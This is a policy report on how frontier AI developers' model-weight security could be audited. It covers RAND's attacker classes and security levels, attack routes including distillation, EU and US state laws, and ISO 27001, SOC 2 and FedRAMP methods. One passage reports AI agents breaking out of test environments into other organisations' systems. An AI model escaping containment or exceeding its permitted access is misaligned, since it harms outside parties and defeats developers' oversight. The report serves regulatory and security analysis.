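# Auditing how frontier AI developers protect model weights: ISO 27001, SOC 2, FedRAMP and nation-state attackers

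## Model weights, their attackers and the vocabulary of audits

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained AI model's abilities. Training is the long computation that adjusts those numbers using very large amounts of text and other data. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, often keep these files private and sell access to the models over the internet.

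Governments have begun to require frontier AI developers to protect their model weights from theft, and someone has to check whether they do. Auditors already check corporate security, and their best-known schemes are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's safeguards; FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services; and CMMC, the US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors. Whether auditors could use any of these to check the protection of weights depends on what a thief would take, who the thief is, and what auditors mean by their terms.

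### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organisation RAND in 2024, is the standard account of this problem and the origin of most of the vocabulary that policymakers and developers now use for it. It focuses on the weights because they combine everything that makes a model expensive to develop, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief might infer the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, from the file itself.

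*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research know-how. A weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability" and can be trained further for new purposes, whereas a secret training method helps only a thief who also has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

Theft of the weights therefore does more than commercial harm. A developer that sells access can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

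### Why a theft may leave no trace

An intruder who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, and the developer's service keeps running as before. The only evidence of the theft is in records of who opened the file and what traffic left the network. An intruder with enough control over the system may avoid creating these records or alter them.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which RAND thinks makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to take advantage of this size by capping the rate at which data can leave any system with access to the weights. Others thought such caps would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

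RAND also states that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who settle into a network for the long term, go undiscovered for years. Its footnote cites a 2017 RAND study of zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and the maker has not yet fixed. The support is weaker than it looks, because that study is more about how long attackers' tools stay secret than how long the attackers do. Many national security experts also told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This evidence is more relevant, though nobody outside can verify it. If the experts are right, the public record undercounts the strongest attackers most. Criminals often reveal a theft by demanding money or selling the goods, so a developer with no known thefts has some evidence that criminals have failed, but much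 less evidence about intelligence agencies.

### Five classes of attacker

Attackers range from amateurs to states with a thousand specialists, so RAND sorted attacks into classes by the resources behind them. It called these classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The table summarizes the definitions, which the 2026 study reproduces.

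| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Example | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries a known trick on any site that might fall for it | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker who works alone and looks for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attempts |
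| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
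| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the handful of operations that a leading state ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations |

Ordinary criminals fall into OC1 to OC3. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, so money is not the main difference between a criminal gang and a state. An OC4 team includes hackers and people trained in recruiting informants and in physical operations. It has legal cover at home and can intercept communications on the networks that carry them. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations could each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The common phrase "nation-state attacker" covers both OC4 and OC5 operations, although OC5 operations have a hundred times the budget and even the strongest states use them rarely.

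RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the safeguards only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's researchers next asked how each class of attacker could reach the weight files. They identified 38 attack routes in nine categories from published work and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at frontier AI companies. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

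Fifteen of the routes are ordinary computer intrusions. An attacker may run unauthorised code through a software flaw, steal or guess a password, break the access control system, or bypass it, for instance by finding a second, less well guarded copy of the weights. Seven routes are physical and range from planting a small device to armed break-in and military takeover. Five work through people, by bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Three go through suppliers. Another three cover wiretaps, attacks on computers with no network connection, and side channels, the faint physical signals that equipment gives off as it works.

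The remaining five are specific to AI. One of them, distillation, doesn't require access to the weights file. The attacker asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Perfectly secure storage of the weights would not have hindered the firms, but they gained only an imitation of some of the models' abilities, which is less than they would have gained from the weights themselves.

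Experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed through each route against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight routes scored 1, the lowest mark, for the three weakest classes, OC1 to OC3, and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals can reasonably ignore those eight routes, and an auditor using a checklist designed for criminal attackers would pass it. The scores are rough. RAND describes them as a centre of mass of expert opinion rather than a calculated average, and the experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

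### What the security levels promise

RAND used the scores to draw up a list of safeguards for each security level. A safeguard against a given attack route belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker could feasibly use that route, and each level includes all the safeguards from the levels below it. RAND then adjusted the lists in several rounds with its experts.

The definitions become more cautious at higher security levels. An SL1 system can likely defeat amateurs, whereas the owner of an SL5 system could plausibly claim that it would defeat most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels, so any claim that a given set of safeguards is "secure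 against nation-states" is open to dispute. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's lists include existing security schemes as single entries, such as the top level of CMMC under SL3 and the FedRAMP High standards under SL4. RAND thus treated compliance with FedRAMP High as one of many measures for holding off an intelligence agency. It also warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor could not have issued SL3 certificates from the 2024 text alone.

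Fuller lists followed in 2026, including one for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). By then the scale was in general use. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, neither company had the protection that RAND thought necessary against even the routine operations of a capable state.

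### The terms auditors use

Auditors work with controls, which are smaller units than security levels. A control is one specific safeguard that an organisation must have, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the US government's main catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. A baseline, such as FedRAMP High, is a fixed selection of controls from the catalogue that every organisation in a category must meet.

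An overlay adds to or changes a baseline for a particular use. NIST is writing overlays on SP 800-53 for AI systems, and they will cover model weights among other components. It first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and has since renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

The scope of an audit is the set of systems, sites and staff that it covers. If a developer commissions an audit of its public chat service but leaves out the machines its researchers use for experiments, the report may be accurate even though the auditors did not check the security of a full copy of the weights on a research server. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A reader who knows only that a company "has SOC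 2" cannot tell how many of these settings the audit covered.

The assessor is the outside person or firm that checks the controls. In an attestation, such as SOC 2, the organisation's management makes claims about its own controls and an accountant signs an opinion on those claims, so the attestation's value depends heavily on what management chose to claim. In a certification, such as ISO 27001, an approved body issues a certificate that the organisation meets a standard, so the certificate's value depends heavily on what the standard contains.

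### Naming the safeguard or naming the result

The requirements used in an audit can be prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive requirement specifies the safeguard, such as encrypting the weights with AES-256, a widely used encryption method. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result, such as keeping the weights out of the hands of organised criminals, and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it.

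The encryption rule is easy to audit. An assessor can check the storage settings, ask where the keys are and record a pass or a fail, and a second assessor would probably reach the same answer. But a company can pass and still lose its weights, because encrypting the main copy doesn't protect a forgotten second copy. Ordinary encryption also protects the weights only in storage, since the computer must decrypt them to run the model. Protecting them while the model runs requires confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured but which RAND did not consider ready for production in mid-2024.

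The rule about organised criminals expresses what a legislator cares about, and it does not go out of date when attackers change their methods. But it is hard to check because no setting corresponds to "safe from organised criminals", so the assessor must either judge the whole system or have someone try to break in.

RAND warned that an organisation can follow a very flexible framework in full and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive one can draw attention away from the organisation's particular weaknesses. It noted that general frameworks had been moving towards flexibility, with each organisation setting its own requirements. RAND found this reasonable when a company risks mainly its own money, but troubling when a breach would harm the public, because companies left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND's own scheme combines the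 two styles, since each level states an outcome (stop this class of attacker) and lists suggested safeguards. An assessor can check whether the safeguards are in place, but whether they achieve the outcome is a matter of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed at SL4 and SL5.

### From listed safeguards to safe weights

Later RAND work on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors identified compliance verification as one of four elements that make such rules effective, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement. Audits are the usual means of verification. An audit can establish that the listed safeguards within its scope existed when the assessor looked, whereas the purpose of a legal duty to protect weights is to prevent them from being stolen or leaked.

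A regulator who concludes from a passed audit that a developer's weights are secure has to assume that the listed controls block the routes a real attacker would take, that the audit's scope includes every copy of the weights, and that the controls keep working after the assessor leaves. RAND's analysis casts doubt on the first assumption in general, because the categories of attack are separate paths to the same file. Extra investment against one does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights.

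The importance of an open route depends on the attacker. A lone professional looking for easy targets may never find it, so an audit against a sound but incomplete list of controls can still be decent evidence of security against OC2 attackers. An intelligence agency with a hundred people and a year to spend will search for that gap. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation's survey of widely used security standards, takes this stronger attacker and sophisticated insiders as its starting point. Given that threat, a statement that a developer "passed its audit" is incomplete unless it specifies which attackers the audited controls could stop.

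## What laws and contracts require for weight security

Legal texts differ in what an assessor can test. A few list safeguards, others state a result to achieve, and several only require the developer to publish a description of its own practices. Some regulators check compliance by reading what the developer sends them, while Illinois will bring in outside auditors.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

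The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duty. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Article doesn't specify which safeguards to use or which attackers to defend against, so an assessor without other guidance would have to decide what "adequate" means.

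The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 55 does not require an outside security audit, so the AI Office has to assess whether a provider's protection is adequate.

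### The list in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail missing from the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code. Georgetown University's research centre CSET called its chapter on safety and security the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

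Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Each signatory first sets a security goal that identifies the attackers its safeguards should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do soon. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, the level that likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders. The goal must cover intelligence agencies only if the signatory expects them to attack. The company makes that judgement first, though the AI Office could dispute it.

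An appendix lists safeguards for each objective. For unreleased weights, these include a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encryption of at least 256-bit strength in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate. Only authorised people and software may access the weights, and the company must review their permissions at least every six months.

An assessor could test most of this directly by asking for the register, searching the network for copies missing from it, and checking the dates of the last two permission reviews. The register is especially useful for checking the audit's scope, because a company that keeps an accurate one cannot easily leave out a research server unnoticed.

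A signatory may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, so an assessor would sometimes have to judge whether two measures are equivalent. The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are free to download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but an assessor would need to compare the models' capabilities to know whether the list applied.

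### The Commission's questions

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date must be right, or nearly so, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

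Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main question was how they reduce the risk of humans or AI stealing the model. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten companies with the most advanced models received the security questions. Virkkunen confirmed to the Polish broadcaster that the Commission's requests went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. A separate set of questions dealt with copyright.

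These requests are the closest Europe has come to official verification of weight security. According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a provider to produce documents showing that it complies with Article 55, and each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Euractiv reported that the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request only after sending a second one. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model. But testing what a model can do reveals little about who can copy its files, so the Commission depends mostly on what the company tells it about weight security.

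A later round of questions showed a weakness in relying on companies to report their own incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In November, Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The questions concerned escaped agents, not stolen weights, but a regulator that depends on self-reporting would face the same difficulty with a theft, and a quiet theft would be harder to spot than an agent attacking a well-known website.

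The episode may also test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal research. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. The Act exempts research activities, but the same people thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, it will also be easier to argue that Article 55 protects weights on research machines before the model goes on sale.

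### California's SB 53

California relies on public disclosure. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Each such company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how its cybersecurity practices keep "unreleased model weights" from being altered or transferred without authorisation by outsiders or its own staff.

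The law doesn't specify any safeguards or level of protection, so a company could satisfy the seventh item on the list with a short paragraph. However, the company must follow its own framework. If it promises that two people will approve every access to the weights and then lets one engineer copy them alone, it has broken the law. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

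An auditor under SB 53 would therefore check a company against whatever it chose to write, and the law gives the company a reason to write little, because a promise of two-person approval can be broken, while nobody can say when a developer has stopped applying "industry-leading safeguards". Publication may push companies to be specific, since researchers, customers and journalists can compare frameworks. In the law's findings, the legislature complained that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and called for "standardized" reporting, but it set no common format for describing security. Companies may also redact whatever would endanger their cybersecurity or reveal trade secrets. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so a future auditor could read it, but SB 53 does not provide for one.

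The law does not define "unreleased", which makes it harder to set an audit's scope. The word probably covers any weights the developer has not published, including those of models that customers use over the internet. A narrower reading would exclude a model's weights as soon as the company put the model on sale, leaving out the most heavily used copies.

SB 53 is weakest on reporting thefts of weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, though harm from a wider catastrophe counts separately. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence agency had copied its model would have no duty to report the theft under this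 definition if the agency only studied the model. If criminals used a stolen model in an attack that injured people, the developer would have to report it, but only after the harm.

The whistleblower provisions use a broader definition, under which damage to or loss of property is enough. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing such incidents who report a violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Without an audit, those employees are probably the state's best source on whether a company follows its framework.

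Two other California measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern the auditors and certifiers of AI. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and the SB 813 draft would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Neither draft set out controls for weights. Rules like these could improve the quality of audits, but auditors would still need a weight-security standard from another source.

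### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature at first passed an audit requirement too, but that it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. New York will therefore rely on companies' own accounts of their weight security, much as California does.

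Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The developer's framework must cover, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The wording is nearly the same as in California's law.

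The Illinois law's duties take effect in stages, so commentators give different starting dates. Lisa Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives 1 January 2027 for the law as a whole. From that date, developers must file a disclosure statement with the state or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The framework, which includes the passage on weights, is due from 1 January 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The yearly audits also begin in 2028, so the law cannot produce any audit evidence about weights before then.

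Nee also writes that the law requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, which is true in the sense that a developer must carry out what its framework describes. The law sets no minimum for what that description must contain. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the auditor's job as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

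Like a SOC 2 attestation, the Illinois audit checks a developer against its own promises. A developer that promises only encryption and passwords, and delivers both, may get a cleaner report than one that promises defences that would stop a foreign intelligence agency and falls slightly short. Yet the first developer's weights are much easier to steal. A regulator would have to read the framework alongside the audit to judge which attackers the promised safeguards could stop. Unlike California, Illinois will still learn whether an independent auditor found those safeguards in place. If a company's framework is detailed, the audit could be solid evidence that its weights are protected against criminals and careless insiders.

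As written, these state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. Only a handful of models now exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, but the firm cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

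### Section 1513 and defence contracts

The US government has more direct leverage over companies that sell to it. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act (US Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, covering components such as source code, training data and model weights. The department must then change its contracting rules to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems to follow the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes this as writing AI security into the defence procurement regulations and the CMMC programme.

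The section lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, but it doesn't list any controls. It also directs the department to draw on the NIST SP 800 series of security documents and to build on CMMC as far as feasible. Both rely heavily on numbered requirements that an assessor can check one at a time, so the framework will probably be auditable in the same way.

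Congress also requires the framework to give priority to the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest cyber attackers most. The framework's strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers that the government uses for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons. This law is the only one of the binding texts that ties the protection of weights to a standard designed with foreign intelligence agencies in mind.

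Congress requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefit of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, and to tailor them narrowly to each contractor's work. The strictness of the top tier will depend on that balance. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, only for a progress report, which was due by mid-June 2026, 180 days after enactment. Contractors have no obligations under section 1513 until the department changes its contracting rules. The section creates no penalty of its own, so a contractor that failed to comply would presumably lose its contract or its eligibility for one.

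Section 1513 applies only to AI systems that the department acquires. A developer could run a fully compliant environment for the Pentagon's model and keep the weights of its newest, unsold model on an ordinary research network without violating the section. SB 53 might cover those weights, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

### Voluntary instruments and a withdrawn export rule

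The other current federal instruments are not binding. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and, as Crowell & Moring notes, left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training computation brings a model within it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes coverage that month. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor could still find useful evidence, but a signatory that skipped the audit or gave the auditor a narrow scope would risk only embarrassment.

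In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a legally binding rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also set security conditions for data-centre operators that wanted standing approval to receive large numbers of advanced chips. FedRAMP High appears to have been the benchmark for those operators' cybersecurity. If so, assessors would have had an existing list of controls to check from the first day, though NIST and FedRAMP had written it for government cloud services, not for weight files. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so there are no audit results to learn from.

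### How many mandates an auditor could check item by item

No binding law now in force lists controls for model weights that an auditor could check. The EU's Code of Practice has such a list, but the code is voluntary and lets developers use other controls instead. Section 1513 will probably lead to a binding list for defence contractors. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer decides how much there is for an auditor to check.

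| Instrument | Who must comply | What it requires for weights | Who verifies | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | A goal: "adequate" protection | AI Office | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Listed controls; equivalents allowed | AI Office | August 2025 | None of its own; Article 55 fines apply |
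| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published description, which the developer must follow | Attorney General; no audit | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published description | State officials; no audit | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published description, which the developer must follow | Independent auditor, yearly | Disclosure statement 2027; framework and audits 2028 | $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
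| Section 1513 | Defence contractors that handle the department's AI | Controls still to come, building on CMMC | Probably CMMC assessors | When the department changes its contract rules | Probably loss of contracts |
| Executive Order 14409 | Volunteers | No binding duty | Nobody with power to compel | 2026 | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Internal controls in general | External auditor | September 2026 | None |
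| Export rule of January 2025 | Exporters of weights and approved data-centre operators | Export licence; apparently FedRAMP High for the operators | Commerce Department | Never enforced | None in practice |

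## How ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP check a control

Model weights need safeguards similar to those auditors have tested on ordinary corporate data for years, and one control is enough to compare the auditors' methods. Suppose a developer requires a named manager to approve each person before they can read the weights, and nobody may approve their own request. Suppose 500 people currently have this permission, which security staff call an access grant. The auditor wants to know whether every grant was properly approved.

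According to State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), a trade-press opinion piece, the main audit schemes share a structure. One outside party writes the rules, another assesses the company against them, a third vouches for the assessor, and the customer receives a document. The article contrasts this with OpenAI's rating of its GPT-6 Astra model as a critical cyber risk, where OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the tests and announced the result.

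The contrast is fair, but it makes the security schemes sound more independent than they are. In all of them, the audited company has a large say in what is in scope, and it normally chooses and pays the assessor. Under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, it also chooses the controls.

| | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | FedRAMP (the older route, Rev5) | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | NIST writes the catalogue and FedRAMP sets the baseline | NIST writes the list and the Pentagon makes it binding |
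| Who selects the controls | The company, after assessing its risks | The company's management | FedRAMP | The Pentagon |
| Who vouches for the assessor | A national accreditation body | State licensing boards, plus review by other accountants | An accreditation body that FedRAMP recognises | The CMMC Accreditation Body |
| What document results | A certificate | An accountant's report | A security plan, a test report and a list of unfixed weaknesses | A score and a certificate |
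| Who can read the details | Mostly the company and its certifier | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Federal agencies | The Pentagon |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly visits | No expiry date, though customers expect a new report each year | As long as monitoring and yearly assessments continue | Three years, with a yearly affirmation |

### ISO 27001 certifies a way of managing risk

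ISO 27001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to find and deal with its security risks. A certificate confirms that this system exists and works, but not that any particular file is safe.

The company first writes a scope statement, which might cover the whole business or only the customer-facing service and the staff who run it. It then assesses the risks within that scope by estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. For each risk, management decides whether to reduce it, avoid it, share it with another party such as an insurer, or accept it. The people responsible for the risks must approve the resulting plan and accept any remaining risk.

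The company then compares its chosen safeguards with the 93 controls in the standard's annex and writes a statement of applicability, the closest thing in ISO 27001 to a checklist. The statement lists the controls the company considers necessary and gives a reason for each annex control left out. Before a certifier arrives, the company must also audit itself and have its senior managers review the results.

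An ISO 27001 certification audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditor reads the scope statement, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and inspects records to see whether they follow the company's security management system. Certifiers must base the length of the audit mainly on the number of people in scope, with adjustments for complexity. A company of 500 people might get around three working weeks of one auditor's time for both stages, to cover everything in scope from staff training to door locks.

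To check the access rule, the auditor would ask for the access policy, select some of the people who can read the weights, and look for their approvals. The annex has controls on granting, reviewing and removing access rights, but it ties them to the company's own policy, so companies with different policies could earn the same certificate. If the policy requires a manager to approve each person, a grant without an approval is a failure to conform. If the policy lets the whole research department read every model's weights, the auditor checks only that nobody outside the department can read them.

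An auditor could object if the risk assessment ignored the theft of weights or if its reasoning made no sense. But the standard allows a company to consider an attack by a foreign intelligence agency, judge it too expensive to stop and have a senior manager accept the risk, so an auditor would find it much harder to object to that decision.

A major nonconformity, meaning a serious failure, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it and the certifier confirms the correction. For a minor nonconformity, a credible plan to correct it is enough. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which samples parts of the system, and repeats the full assessment in the third year. It can suspend a certificate and then withdraw it or narrow its scope. Outsiders usually see only the certificate, which gives the scope in a sentence or two. They rarely see the statement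 of applicability, so they cannot tell whether the company requires approval for each person's access, or whether the auditor checked any grants of access to the weights.

### SOC 2 tests management's description

SOC 2 gives the reader far more detail. The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria are broad statements of results. For example, the company has to authorise users before giving them credentials, and to grant, change and remove access taking into account people's roles and least privilege, the principle that nobody should have more access than their work requires.

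In a SOC 2 audit, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on management's written description of the system and of the controls meant to satisfy the criteria. State of AI is right that the company does not write the criteria and that other accountants review the firm. But the firm tests the company's own controls, so a control such as "a manager approves each person who can read the weights" appears in the report only if management included it or the firm insisted that the criteria could not be met without something like it.

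A Type 1 report covers a single date. The accountant judges whether the description is accurate and whether the controls, if followed, would meet the criteria. For the access rule, this might mean reading the procedure, looking at the approval software and following one request through it. The accountant does not check whether staff followed the rule last month.

A Type 2 report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and adds tests of whether the controls worked throughout. The accountant would ask for a list of every grant of access made in the period, select some of them, and check whether each was approved before access began. The report describes each test and its result, so a customer can see, for example, that one of the selected grants had no approval. Accountants call such a finding an exception. The accountant may still issue a clean opinion after deciding that the criterion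 was met despite the exception, perhaps because a monthly review caught the improper grant. The exception is then listed later in the report.

The population from which the accountant draws a sample matters as much as the tests. If it includes only access grants made in the last twelve months, it omits a researcher who received access three years ago and has since changed jobs. A separate control, the regular review of existing permissions, has to catch that person, and the accountant has to test that review too.

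Many companies run on a large cloud provider's machines, and a SOC 2 report may "carve out" that provider, meaning the accountant does not test the provider's controls. The reader must get the provider's own SOC 2 report to learn who at the cloud company could reach the disks. A developer that trains on rented computers could therefore have a clean report that does not cover the administrators of the hardware holding its weights.

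Customers normally sign a confidentiality agreement to read a SOC 2 report. Nobody can suspend or revoke the report the way a certifier can withdraw an ISO certificate. It becomes dated instead, and companies commission a new one each year because customers ask for it.

### SP 800-53 and its three methods

FedRAMP and CMMC start from lists of controls that the company does not write. Both lists come from NIST's SP 800-53, which has more than a thousand controls and additions to controls in 20 families, such as access control, staff security and physical protection. Each entry has a code and a statement, and many have blanks for an organisation or regulator to fill in. For example, AC-2, on managing accounts, requires people in roles the organisation names to approve requests to create accounts, and requires the organisation to review accounts at an interval it sets.

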